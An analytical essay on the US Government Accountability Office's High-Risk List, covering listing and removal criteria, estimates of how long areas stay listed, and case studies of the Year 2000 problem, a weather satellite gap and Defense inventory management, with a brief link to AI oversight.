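# Why some government oversight weaknesses persist for decades and what that implies for AI

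## How the federal High-Risk List works

The High-Risk List is a public list of the US federal operations most vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement, or most in need of transformation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, began it in 1990 with 14 entries. Each entry, which GAO calls an area, can be a single programme, such as federal flood insurance, or a weakness across the whole government, such as cybersecurity. GAO reports on the areas about every two years, usually at the start of a new Congress, and removes one only when it judges the problem fixed.

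GAO has since added 54 areas and removed 29. The list is now a 35-year record of which weaknesses officials fixed and which remained after those officials left. The record is also relevant to the US offices that now check AI systems, because they get their money and legal powers from the same Congress and take direction from the same White House.

### What GAO can and cannot do

GAO calls itself "the audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress" in its *High-Risk Series* (2022), a study of how areas came off the list. The president nominates and the Senate confirms its head, the comptroller general, for a single 15-year term. Most of GAO's work is requested by congressional committees or required by law. As GAO's acting head, Brown (2026) told Senate appropriators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that this work consistently takes 95 percent or more of the office's resources.

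GAO is part of the legislative branch, and the agencies it audits answer to the president. GAO can publish its findings and recommend changes to an agency. If a statute prevents the change, it can put a "matter for congressional consideration" to Congress. It cannot order an agency or Congress to act, and a recommendation that nobody has yet carried out stays open.

The High-Risk List gets its force from Congress. GAO recommended, for instance, that Congress let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury, so that the Treasury could stop payments to dead people. In December 2020 Congress allowed the sharing for three years. The Treasury later determined that the data had helped it identify, prevent or recover $109 million in payment errors in 2024, the first of those years, and Congress has since made the arrangement permanent. Brown counted more than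 30 provisions in the fiscal 2026 spending bills alone that drew on GAO's findings. Many of GAO's recommendations remain open, and in October 2025 it estimated that carrying them out could yield between $132 billion and $251 billion.

### How an area gets on

GAO decides which areas to put on the High-Risk List using guidance it wrote in 2000, which covers two kinds of risk. The first is harm to people or to the work of government. GAO considers whether the risk involves public health or safety, the delivery of services, national security, economic growth, or privacy and citizens' rights, and whether it could lead to injury, loss of life or the failure of a programme. The second is financial loss, for which at least $1 billion must be at risk, for example in assets that could lose value, revenue the government fails to collect, or improper payments. Before listing an area, GAO also considers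 whether the agency already has an effective remedy under way.

GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), the latest full update, lists these as factors to consider but gives no formula for combining them, so each listing is a matter of GAO's judgement. The newest area, federal disaster assistance, clearly qualified. In 2024 the United States had 27 disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in economic damage, Congress had appropriated at least $448 billion for disaster assistance over ten years, and more than 30 federal entities work on recovery.

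### How an area gets off

To leave the list, an area has to meet five removal criteria. GAO rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met. A criterion is met when no significant action remains, partially met when the agency has taken some but not all of the necessary steps, and not met when it has taken few or none. Since 2015 GAO has shown the ratings on a five-pointed star, with one point for each criterion. If an area has several parts, GAO rates them separately and then gives the area a composite rating.

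The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Flood Insurance Program, which GAO added to the High-Risk List in 2006 because its premiums generally could not cover losses in years of catastrophic flooding. In 2025 the program was the only one of the 36 rated areas to meet all five criteria.

| Criterion | What GAO looks for | GAO's grounds for rating flood insurance "met" |
|---|---|---|
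| Leadership commitment | Strong commitment and support at the top | FEMA's leaders brought in a new way of setting premiums and carried out many GAO recommendations |
| Capacity | The people and resources to resolve the risk | FEMA put the new method fully into effect |
| Action plan | A plan that defines the root cause and the solutions, with steps to complete them | FEMA completed several planning efforts, among them one on getting more people to buy cover |
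| Monitoring | A programme that independently checks whether the fixes work and last | FEMA regularly evaluates the accuracy of its risk models |
| Demonstrated progress | Progress in carrying out the fixes and resolving the risk | FEMA met the other four criteria and went on acting on GAO's recommendations |

Most of these ratings result from a technical reform. In October 2021, FEMA began pricing policies by the risk to each property instead of by broad flood zone, using data from commercial catastrophe models and accounting for more sources of flooding and the cost of rebuilding. GAO credits the change with $1.24 billion in savings over three fiscal years.

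Flood insurance nevertheless remains on the list. As of February 2025 the programme owed the Treasury $22.5 billion, even though Congress had cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. FEMA now has the information to calculate a full-risk premium for every policy, but it cannot repeal the discounts Congress has legislated, which keep premiums below that level. GAO thinks FEMA will probably never repay the debt, and expects that trying to would lead some policyholders to drop their cover.

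In January 2025, GAO had nine open matters on flood insurance for Congress to consider. It suggested that Congress could cancel the programme's debt, then either pay openly for the shortfall from discounted premiums or let FEMA charge full-risk premiums immediately, with need-based help for policyholders. Congress has to choose between cheap insurance and a solvent programme, or pay for both. GAO wrote that comprehensive reform could determine whether flood insurance stays on the High-Risk List.

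So an agency can do nearly everything GAO asks and remain listed, because the criteria mostly measure the agency's performance, while the remaining exposure comes from the statute. The fifth criterion, demonstrated progress, is also less demanding than its name suggests. GAO raised flood insurance to "met" on it despite a debt of $22.5 billion, and the first reason it gave was that FEMA had met the other four criteria. The rating is much stronger evidence that FEMA carried out its fixes than that taxpayers are protected from the cost of the next big flood.

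Most areas are far from this point. In 2025, 14 of the 36 had not fully met any criterion, including federal oversight of food safety, which had partially met three and not met two. Ratings can also fall, as they did for three areas between 2023 and 2025.

### What Congress and the White House contribute

GAO marks 18 of the 38 current areas, including flood insurance and food safety, as likely to need legislation. One area, surface transportation funding, depends so heavily on Congress that GAO does not rate it.

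Congress can also supply capacity that an agency lacks. It created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to wind up failed savings and loan institutions and sell their assets. Congress later gave the corporation more money, required management reforms, and set up a task force to hand its remaining work and staff to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. GAO took the corporation off the list in 1995.

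Many high-risk areas involve several agencies, and no agency head can give orders to another. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agency budgets and management, can bring them together. For example, the High-Risk List once included agencies' purchases of goods and services through one another's contracts. GAO traced abuses of this practice to unclear roles, weak internal controls and poor training. OMB set up a working group on those causes, Congress required controls and regular reports, and GAO removed the area from the list in 2013.

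Federal law requires OMB to review the programmes that GAO lists. OMB also convenes meetings where its officials, GAO and the leaders of the responsible agency discuss the agency's plans for an area. Between 2021 and the 2025 update, OMB held such meetings on 23 areas, and GAO expected it to cover all the listed areas before the next update, in 2027. GAO reports that the meetings led to greater progress. GAO took part in the meetings, so its assessment is not independent, but it fits the wider finding in GAO's 2022 study that leaders' commitment is the critical element in starting and sustaining progress.

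### The list since February 2025

The list has had 38 areas since February 2025. Gene Dodaro gave the same number in his final testimony as comptroller general, GAO's *Government Performance* (December 2025), and GAO's *High Risk List* page shows no additions since. GAO can add an area between updates, as it did with personnel security clearances in 2018.

None of the 38 areas is about AI, but GAO discusses it within the cybersecurity area, where it wants the government to better understand what private companies are developing. The lack of a separate AI area does not mean that GAO considers federal oversight of AI sound. GAO based the 2025 update mainly on reports it had issued before February 2025, and its ratings cover agencies' actions through the end of the 118th Congress in early January 2025. The ratings therefore predate the second Trump administration, and the 2027 update will be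 the first to rate agencies in light of that administration's changes to them.

### Limits on GAO's leverage

GAO has had fewer people to do this work each year. Its budget has been flat since fiscal 2024, and even with the increase Brown requested for fiscal 2027, its workforce would be 10.2 percent smaller than at the end of fiscal 2024.

A harder limit on GAO's work is access to information. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order, placed teams in the agencies, and told agency heads to give its central office full and prompt access to unclassified records and computer systems. GAO spent 18 months examining what six of these teams could access and whether the agencies had kept the data secure, and published the results in *DOGE* (2026) on 29 September. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Education Department,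 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission gave incomplete answers. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to GAO's requests for information on system access.

GAO established that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at the first four agencies, but it could not determine the extent of that access.

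The agencies gave reasons that other agencies could use against other audits. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026), three agencies cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also complained of an undue burden on its operations. NOAA's general counsel doubted that GAO had the legal authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, and minority members had asked for this audit. GAO replied that it has a statutory right to the records, keeps them as confidential as the agency must, and had routinely obtained the same kind of information from these agencies before. The last point is probably the most revealing, since it suggests that the agencies became less willing to cooperate even though the law had not changed.

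In August, GAO also could not verify whether all DOGE employees had completed mandatory steps to avoid conflicts of interest, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*. GAO has listed information security as a government-wide high-risk area since 1997, so refusals like these affect the evidence it uses to rate the areas.

The administration's objection also extends beyond DOGE. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke budget law by withholding money Congress had appropriated. The administration dismisses these opinions, arguing that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive, according to Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*.

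GAO has had only an acting head, Orice Williams Brown, since Dodaro left in December 2025. On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, for the full 15-year term. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three candidates to the president, but this time it never met. A Senate committee approved Ueland by eight votes to seven, along party lines, on 1 December (FedScoop, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). The full Senate has yet to vote. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has kept the nomination out of the group vote on other nominees, according to *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026).

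Ueland told the committee that he would be neither "a stooge" nor "a lackey". In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees argued that if one party came to see the office's leadership as partisan, its staff could lose the credibility that makes their work useful, even if that work remained rigorous. The committee's Republican chairman, Rand Paul, granted that GAO is objective but complained that waste and fraud had grown worse under Dodaro. He blamed Congress, which he said had not acted on GAO's recommendations.

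If the Senate confirms Ueland, GAO will publish its 2027 ratings under a comptroller general who has just left OMB. OMB convenes the meetings on high-risk areas, and GAO has been disputing OMB's budget decisions.

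## How long areas stay on the list

The 29 areas GAO has removed from the High-Risk List stayed on it for a median of six years, and 16 of them left within six years. The 38 areas on the list in February 2025 had been there for a median of 17 years, and 23 of them for at least 16 years. Both medians are calculated from the dates GAO gives for each area in its 2025 update.

Neither the six-year median for removed areas nor the 17-year median for current ones is a good guide to how long a new area will stay. The six-year median covers only finished stays, so it leaves out the areas that agencies have found hardest to fix. If the five areas listed since 1990 all left tomorrow, it would rise to eight years, even though agencies would have solved their oldest problems. The 17-year median overrepresents slow cases because quick ones leave the list sooner, just as long-stay patients make up a larger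 share of a hospital ward on any one night than of its admissions. It also counts only the time so far, since all 38 of those stays are still running.

### Estimating a typical stay

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They usually use the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it has lasted. The estimates below apply that method to GAO's dates and are not GAO's own.

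GAO gives dates for 67 areas, the 29 removed and the 38 current ones. Disaster assistance and federal prisons had been on the list for less than three years by February 2025, so 65 areas reached the three-year mark. One of them, the 2010 Census, left after three years, and the other 64, or 98.5 percent, remained. Two current areas added in 2022 had been on the list for only three years, so 62 areas reached four years. Three of those left, and 59, or 95.2 percent, remained. Multiplying 98.5 percent by 95.2 percent gives 93.7 percent, the estimated share of all areas that stay longer than four years. Repeating this step for each length of stay at which GAO removed an area produces the whole table.

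| Years on the list | Areas that reached this point | Areas GAO removed at this point | Estimated share still listed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65 | 1 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 62 | 3 | 93.7% |
| 5 | 57 | 4 | 87.1% |
| 6 | 53 | 8 | 74.0% |
| 8 | 43 | 2 | 70.5% |
| 11 | 37 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 12 | 35 | 1 | 64.8% |
| 13 | 32 | 2 | 60.8% |
| 14 | 30 | 1 | 58.7% |
| 15 | 28 | 1 | 56.6% |
| 18 | 23 | 1 | 54.2% |
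| 20 | 18 | 1 | 51.2% |
| 24 | 12 | 1 | 46.9% |
| 29 | 9 | 1 | 41.7% |

About 26 percent of areas leave the list within six years and 43 percent within fifteen. About half remain after twenty years. The estimated median stay is 24 years, when the share still listed first drops below half. This is four times the median stay for areas that have been removed.

The median of 24 years is the least certain of these figures because few areas have been on the list that long. One more removal at the 20-year mark would have lowered it to 20. The 14 original areas, listed in 1990, provide a check that needs no estimating because their history covers the full 35 years. Four had left the list by 1995 and eight by 2005. Only one more has left since, in 2019, and the other five are still on it.

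An area's chance of leaving the list also falls with time. GAO removed about 4 percent of areas a year during their first six years on the list, about 3 percent a year from then until the fifteenth year, and less than 2 percent a year after that. Only five areas have left after fifteen years or more. The easier problems probably leave early and the harder ones remain, so the decline does not prove that a listing becomes less effective with age.

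### Fewer areas are leaving

GAO removed 11 areas between 1995 and 2001, 12 between 2003 and 2013, and six between 2015 and 2025, with none in 2015 or 2025. The list grew from roughly 20 areas after the 2001 update to 30 after the 2013 update, so the share of listed areas removed fell more steeply than the number removed.

New areas have become much less likely to leave the list quickly. Of the 32 areas that GAO listed up to 2001, 12 left within six years. Of the 29 it listed between 2003 and 2019, only four did. Two of those were censuses, one was a looming gap in weather satellite data, and one was security clearances, which GAO put back on the list in 2018. The 26 percent estimate averages over both periods, so 14 percent (four in 29) is probably a better guess for an area that GAO adds today.

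Part of the reason may be that GAO now lists problems that no single entity is responsible for. It marks 18 current areas as needing coordinated effort across several entities. Of the 29 current areas that it added in 2001 or later, 17 have this mark, compared with only one of the nine older areas, cybersecurity. This comparison leaves out removed areas, which GAO does not mark in this way. GAO may also have become stricter, and the dates alone cannot rule that out.

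GAO prefers a more generous count, which includes areas it has narrowed by taking part of the area off the list and keeping the rest. By that count, about 53 percent of all the areas it has ever listed have been removed or narrowed. Removals alone come to 43 percent, so roughly one area in ten has been narrowed but not removed. The estimates above don't count that progress, some of which has been valuable. For example, GAO credited improvements in the Energy Department's management of contracts and projects with nearly $14.5 billion in benefits and with the narrowing of that area in 2009 and 2013.

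An area can get worse even after GAO narrows its entry. GAO narrowed the one on federal buildings and land in 2011 and 2021, but lowered the area's rating in 2025. The government's backlog of deferred maintenance had grown from $170 billion in 2017 to $370 billion in 2024.

### Areas that came back

The estimates count every removal as a success, but several did not last. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal insurer of private pensions, left the list in 1995 after five years. GAO listed its insurance programmes in 2003 and removed them in 2023. The second removal may well last longer than the first, but GAO based it partly on the corporation's own projection of a very low risk of insolvency over the next 15 years, and said it would keep monitoring the funds.

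The Postal Service was off the list for only two years. GAO removed an entry on its "transformation efforts and long-term outlook" in 2007 and added one on its "financial viability" in 2009, during the financial crisis. The Postal Service lost $16 billion over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and its unfunded liabilities and debt were $181 billion in 2024. It expects the fund that supports its retirees' health benefits to run out in 2031, after which it would have to pay about $6 billion a year in premiums. GAO attributes these financial problems to a conflict between the level of service Congress expects and the revenue the Postal Service can raise. Better management cannot resolve that conflict without a decision by Congress.

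GAO has also listed each of the last three censuses. Each had its own entry, so GAO could close it once the count was over and the Census Bureau had dealt with what went wrong. Together they were on the list for 13 years. For the 2020 Census, the bureau made progress on concerns about data quality, set up a high-level governance group and carried out GAO's priority recommendations. Those steps could also help with the next count, and GAO is already watching the planning for 2030.

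Air traffic control has not returned to the list under its own name. GAO removed the Federal Aviation Administration's modernisation programme in 2009, after 14 years. In 2023 an operational risk assessment found 51 of the agency's 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable, because of shortages of spare parts, funding shortfalls or gaps in what the systems could do, and another 54 potentially unsustainable. The assessment covered the equipment and the old entry covered the programme to replace it, so GAO was not necessarily wrong to remove the entry. But a successful modernisation programme should not leave three-quarters of the systems unsustainable or potentially unsustainable 14 years later.

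GAO now discusses these systems under its government-wide area on buying and managing information technology, which it added in 2015 and rated lower in 2025 than in 2023. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025*, Congress provided money for the modernisation in 2025 and required quarterly reports on how the agency spends it.

These returns change the estimates a good deal. If pension insurance, the Postal Service, the census and security clearances each count as a single unbroken stay, the share of areas that leave within six years falls from 26 to 18 percent, and the estimated median stay rises from 24 to 29 years. This method overstates how long areas stay on the list, because it counts years off the list as years on it. The first method understates it, so the true figures are probably somewhere in between.

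### How well the list measures failure

All of these figures depend on GAO's judgement. GAO decides which problems to list, recommends remedies and then rates whether agencies have resolved the problems, partly by whether they followed its advice. An agency that used a different remedy might have to work harder to convince GAO that it had resolved the problem than one that followed GAO's recommendations.

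The ratings are also coarse. "Partially met" covers everything from an agency's first real steps to having one step left, so it can do years of useful work without a change of rating. Of the 33 areas that GAO rated in both 2023 and 2025, ten improved on at least one criterion, three declined and 20 did not change.

Evidence from outside GAO supports the long listing of some of the oldest areas. The Defense Department's financial management has been on the list since 1995, and the department is the only major federal agency that has never received a clean audit opinion, although the Marine Corps recently obtained one. Tax enforcement has been on the list since 1990. The Internal Revenue Service projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion in 2022 taxes on time and that it will eventually collect about $90 billion of that.

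A harder objection is that some programmes may be risky however well officials run them. Dodaro (2025) told senators in *Confronting High Risks and Fiscal Challenges* that the size, scope and complexity of the federal government "create inherent risks". For example, GAO has listed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, since 1990. The main reason is improper payments, which are payments that are the wrong amount, should not have been made, or lack enough documentation. A programme that pays out $500 billion a year would reach GAO's $1 billion threshold for financial risk if 0.2 percent of its payments were improper.

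Medicare has been on the list for 35 years partly because of its size and partly because Congress has not made changes that could reduce its costs. In 2019 the agency that runs Medicare finished cutting its payments for certain hospital outpatient services to roughly what it pays physicians' practices for the same work, and it estimated a saving of $864 million in fiscal 2023 alone. GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress equalise such payments more widely, which the Congressional Budget Office estimates could save $156.9 billion over ten years. NASA's management of its large purchases has been on the list just as long, but that risk depends much more on how NASA plans and runs its projects, so the long stay is a stronger sign of weak management.

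### The savings GAO counts

GAO responds to doubts about the list mainly by pointing to the money it has saved. It attributes nearly $759 billion in financial benefits to progress on high-risk areas from fiscal 2006, when it began counting, through fiscal 2024, or about $40 billion a year. Fiscal 2025 added $52 billion, bringing the total to about $811 billion. GAO (2026) reports $62.7 billion in benefits from all of its work that year, so high-risk areas accounted for more than four-fifths.

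According to the GAO Office of Inspector General, staff can claim a benefit only if an agency or Congress has completed or nearly completed the action that produced it, generally within the past two fiscal years, and staff can show that GAO's work influenced that action. GAO prefers estimates from outside bodies, such as the affected agency. It also subtracts the cost of the action and counts benefits for no more than five years, so it calls its totals conservative.

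GAO mostly checks its benefit claims internally. Its inspector general audited ten claims of at least $1 billion each for fiscal 2009 and found a reasonable basis for $24.95 billion, 58 percent of that year's total. GAO adjusted some amounts before publishing them. Outsiders have had less information. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reviewing the Data* (2021), GAO's annual reports itemised only about $640 billion of the $1.1 trillion in benefits it claimed for 1999 to 2019. GAO later gave the researcher a list of 1,679 benefits, which the foundation published and sorted by agency without recalculating them.

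Some claims also depend on events that haven't happened yet. GAO's examples of benefits in high-risk areas include $7.5 billion from treating radioactive waste at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State with grout instead of glass. GAO had recommended that the Energy Department study other ways to dispose of the waste, but the saving depends on a final agreement between the department and its regulators.

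GAO's entire net cost in fiscal 2025 was about $940 million. If only a tenth of the $52 billion credited to the high-risk work that year actually resulted from it, the work would still have returned more than five times what the whole office cost.

The savings are much weaker evidence that agencies fix the areas. GAO counted average savings of about $39 billion a year from fiscal 2006 to 2021 and about $46 billion a year from 2022 to 2025, a rise that inflation may explain. Removals slowed over the same two decades, so large savings evidently do not depend on areas leaving the list. Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, has been on the list since 2003. Tighter limits on federal payments for states' experiments with it produced the largest single benefit that GAO recorded for fiscal 2026, $16.1 billion.

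## The Year 2000 computer problem and the weather satellite gap, both fixed within six years

GAO put the Year 2000 computer problem on the High-Risk List in February 1997 and took it off in January 2001. It added a looming gap in weather satellite data in 2013 and removed it in 2019. These stays of four and six years were short for a list where the estimated median is 24 years. In both cases officials were working towards a deadline they could not postpone.

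### The two-digit date

For decades programmers had stored years as two digits, such as 98 for 1998, to save storage. GAO explained to Congress in 1998 that this format made 2000 indistinguishable from 1900, because both were stored as 00. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of a pensioner born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 99 to get 64. In 2000, it would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35. Such errors could have affected loans, tax records and benefit payments.

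Each repair was fairly simple, but there were a great many. Willemssen (1999), GAO's director for civil agencies' information systems, told a House committee in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* that many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old, poorly documented and written in obsolete languages. Some applications had millions of lines of code, and programmers had to examine every line for dates.

The government started slowly. An interagency group first met in late 1995, and a House subcommittee held the first hearing in April 1996. The subcommittee soon began grading agencies on public report cards. From May 1997, OMB required the 24 major departments and agencies to report quarterly on how many of their mission-critical systems were ready. OMB's second report sorted the agencies into three tiers. OMB found too little progress at four agencies and was concerned about 12 others, and in 1998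 it made all 16 report monthly.

In February 1998 President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and chose John Koskinen to chair it. Koskinen had been OMB's deputy director for management until July 1997, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998). He oversaw the agencies' work, was the government's chief spokesman on the problem, and dealt with the states, private industry and other countries, whose failures could have disrupted federal programmes.

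GAO wrote guides that agencies across the government used to assess and repair systems, test them, plan for failures and manage the first day of 2000. In the assessment guide, GAO told agencies to begin by listing their mission-critical systems. This was a big job. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before this work.

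Congress held more than 100 hearings on the Year 2000 problem in four years. In October 1998 it passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared information about their repairs. It also approved $3.35 billion in emergency money, including $1.1 billion for the Defense Department. The Treasury received about $651 million, the most of any civilian department, and said it could not have made some of its critical systems ready without that money. Federal cost estimates rose from an early $2.3 billion to $8.38 billion.

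The table shows the share of mission-critical systems that agencies reported ready. The June 1999 figure comes from OMB testimony, the December figure from OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), and the others from Willemssen's testimony.

| Date | Mission-critical systems reported ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| August 1997 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
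| May 1998 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| November 1998 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| March 1999 | 92% |
| June 1999 | 93% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

In June 1998 Willemssen warned that agencies would miss OMB's March 1999 deadline at their current pace, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998). The share of systems counted as ready had risen by only five points in the latest quarter. At that rate it would have reached 55 percent by February 1999, but it reached 79 percent. Part of this acceleration came from agencies counting a system as ready only after they had tested and installed it, so months of earlier work showed up late in the figures.

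The figures were also based on agencies' own reports, some of which were wrong. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that 54 systems run by outside Medicare contractors were ready at the end of 1998. An independent reviewer found serious problems, and GAO concluded that none of the 54 was ready.

When 2000 began, there were no major national failures. The Defense Department could not process information from one satellite intelligence system, which returned to full operation on 3 January. An airport system that warns of dangerous wind shear failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in severe weather.

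### Was the money wasted?

So little went wrong that some critics concluded most of the spending had been unnecessary. The United States spent about $100 billion, counting companies and all levels of government. Worldwide estimates range from Koskinen's $200 billion to the $500 billion cited in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005).

Quiggin's main evidence was the countries that did little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble at the new year. Neither did many small businesses that had made no preparations. Quiggin also argued that evidence was available in advance, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Their accounting systems were already handling the new dates, and no critical system was reported to have failed. He thought most organisations should have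 waited and repaired whatever broke, fixing in advance only the few critical systems that had to run continuously.

Some people had doubts before the date as well. In December 1999 the Cambridge computer scientist Anderson (1999) published *The Millennium Bug*, a study of his own university's systems subtitled "Reasons not to Panic". He complained that there had been a lot of noise about the problem but little hard data.

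The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the money spent on repairs had been necessary. It argued that the United States was more computerised than countries such as Italy and Russia and had more interconnected systems. Countries that started late could also use American diagnostic tools and experience, and many set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the repair.

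In the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen gave an example of how latecomers benefited. Engineers had feared that date-sensitive chips would stop lifts, and it took about a year of testing to show that lifts were safe. Anyone who started later could skip that work. But he said that large banks could not have left their repairs until the last minute, and that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000 without further work after early 1998.

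Quiggin found these replies weak. He argued that computers were widespread in Italy too, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. He also asked why Australia had not copied other countries' work if that was enough. But copying worked only because some countries had gone first, and in early 1998 nobody knew which equipment was safe.

The Senate committee's own evidence supports part of Quiggin's case. In late 1998, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into equipment to fail, but tests a year later put the rate at 0.001 percent. Medicare provides a rare record of what happened to unrepaired systems. Its contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and officials traced most of them to doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their computers. These failures resulted in returned paperwork.

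Quiggin and Koskinen disagreed less than it seems, because Quiggin accepted that some critical systems needed advance repair and Koskinen accepted that many smaller organisations had coped at the last minute. The argument that the repairs wasted money is strongest for small firms and ordinary equipment, and much weaker for the big federal payment systems, which agencies could not have rebuilt in a few days while people waited for their benefits. Neither the US nor the Australian government ever compared the costs with the benefits, so nobody can say how much of the money was well spent.

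Quiggin's explanation for the spending is useful whoever is right about the total. A manager who advised waiting would gain little if nothing broke and be blamed if something did, while advising a full repair carried almost no risk because an uneventful new year would look like success. Because the date was fixed, any failure would have been public and easy to blame on someone. This helped get the work done and probably made some of it excessive.

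### The weather satellite gap

The United States relies on two kinds of weather satellite. Geostationary satellites keep a fixed view of the country, while polar-orbiting satellites pass close to the poles as the earth turns beneath them and so observe the whole globe. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs both kinds, and the Defense Department runs polar-orbiting satellites in an early-morning orbit.

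A replacement satellite takes years to build, launch and bring into service. If the old one fails first, forecasters lose its data until the new one is working. By 2013 NOAA officials acknowledged a substantial risk of such a gap in polar orbit. They could not say how long it would last, because that depended on when the ageing satellites failed and how soon the new ones were ready. GAO listed the area because a gap would make forecasts and warnings of hurricanes and floods less accurate and less timely.

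NOAA therefore had to get the next satellite into orbit and prepare for the possibility that it would be late. Its mitigation plan identified other sources of data that could fill part of a gap, and the steps needed to make them usable. GAO objected that the plan did not give the cost and effects of each option or a timetable for testing them, and NOAA expanded it. NOAA also invited GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general to its monthly programme meetings, so the auditors could follow cost, schedule and technical problems as they arose. Congress funded this work through the 2013 disaster relief act that followed Hurricane Sandy, and held several hearings on the satellites between 2013 and 2017.

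In 2017 GAO dropped the geostationary satellites from the area, since NOAA and NASA had launched a new one and had backups in orbit. It also added the Defense Department, which had been slow to plan a replacement for its own polar-orbiting satellites and was relying on one well past its expected life. Congress had already started to put pressure on the department by withholding certain funds, in one defence act until the department submitted a plan for its weather satellites, and in the next until it had briefed Congress on how it would meet its main weather requirements.

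NOAA launched its new polar-orbiting satellite, NOAA-20, in November 2017. By March 2019 it was supplying data for forecasts, and GAO removed the area from the list. That decision was sound for NOAA, which had a working satellite in orbit, but optimistic for the Defense Department, which had only a plan to launch its replacement, the Weather System Follow-on–Microwave satellite, in 2022. The replacement did not launch until April 2024, so the department's older satellites had to last about two years longer than planned.

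### What the fixed dates contributed

Officials knew exactly when the Year 2000 deadline would arrive. They didn't know when the old satellites would stop working, but they couldn't postpone that either. A deadline the government set itself had less effect. OMB set March 1999 as the date for finishing repairs, and 11 of the 24 large agencies missed it. By mid-December, two weeks before the real deadline, only the Defense and Justice Departments still had mission-critical systems to finish, eight in all.

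Officials could also count what they had left to do. OMB's last report before the new year covered 6,175 systems, each either ready or not, and NOAA had a short schedule of launches. Unlike a loosely defined aim such as better management, these countable tasks made delay hard to hide and gave GAO something definite to check at the end.

Agencies needed someone in charge as well as a deadline. In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no central programme for the repairs, an incomplete list of its critical systems and no schedule, although it faced the same deadline as everyone else. After GAO's criticism it set up a strong programme office, and it finished work on most of its systems by June 1999. Koskinen had the same role for the whole government. In the satellite case, NOAA was responsible for its own launches from the start, while the Defense Department's planning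 lagged until Congress withheld money.

The FAA's record also suggests how much the kind of problem matters. The agency repaired the dates in its computer systems in less than two years, but its modernisation of air traffic control, which was on the High-Risk List at the same time, stayed there for 14 years. Similarly, the Defense Department announced a "Y2K like" approach to tracking the repair of its financial systems in September 1999, but its financial management is still on the list. The department had learned from the Year 2000 work that such efforts need its most senior leaders, but it faced no date on which its unreliable accounts would stop it from operating.

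The other quick removals of recent years were security clearances, which went back on the list, and two censuses. The censuses fit the same pattern because a census has a fixed date every ten years.

These cases cannot show that the deadline itself made the difference, because problems with a fixed date also tend to be limited ones. In its comments on GAO's review of the Year 2000 work, OMB called the date change a finite problem with a fixed deadline, much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. GAO agreed that the problem was unique, but thought that central leadership and many of the same methods would work elsewhere. OMB's caution has held up better, since GAO listed information security in the same month as the Year 2000 problem and has never removed it.

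Much of the organisation built for the date change was temporary. The Senate's special committee closed on 29 February 2000, and the council issued its final report in March. By September GAO was warning that the government had not kept up the same focused leadership, and it suggested that Congress create a permanent federal chief information officer. OMB opposed a new office, arguing that its deputy director for management already had the necessary authority. GAO was concerned that the deputy director had too many other duties to work on the subject full time, as Koskinen had for the two years before the deadline.

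## Defense Department supply chains, removed after 29 years

No deadline like 1 January 2000 forced the Defense Department to fix its supply system. GAO put the department's inventory management on the High-Risk List in 1990 and removed the last part of that area in 2019. No other area that has left the list stayed on it as long.

### Too much stock, in unknown places

The department keeps millions of spare parts, uniforms, medical supplies and other support items, which it calls secondary inventory. Their value rose from $43 billion in 1980 to about $100 billion in 1990, and GAO estimated in *Defense Inventory Management* (1992) that about $40 billion of this was excess.

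Much of the overbuying came from bad data. For one part of a fighter engine, the Air Force assumed in 1985 that 20 percent of the units needing repair would not be worth repairing. Two years later it was using 1 percent, a figure taken from actual records. Thirteen Army divisions held $184 million of excess parts that they had not reported to the Army's buying commands, which were buying 1,669 of the same items for $66.9 million. When managers noticed that an order was unnecessary, they often let it stand to avoid ending a contract.

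GAO also blamed a belief that keeping large stocks was the way to ensure every order was filled. This probably made sense to the people ordering stock, who would hear about a missing part much sooner than about having too many.

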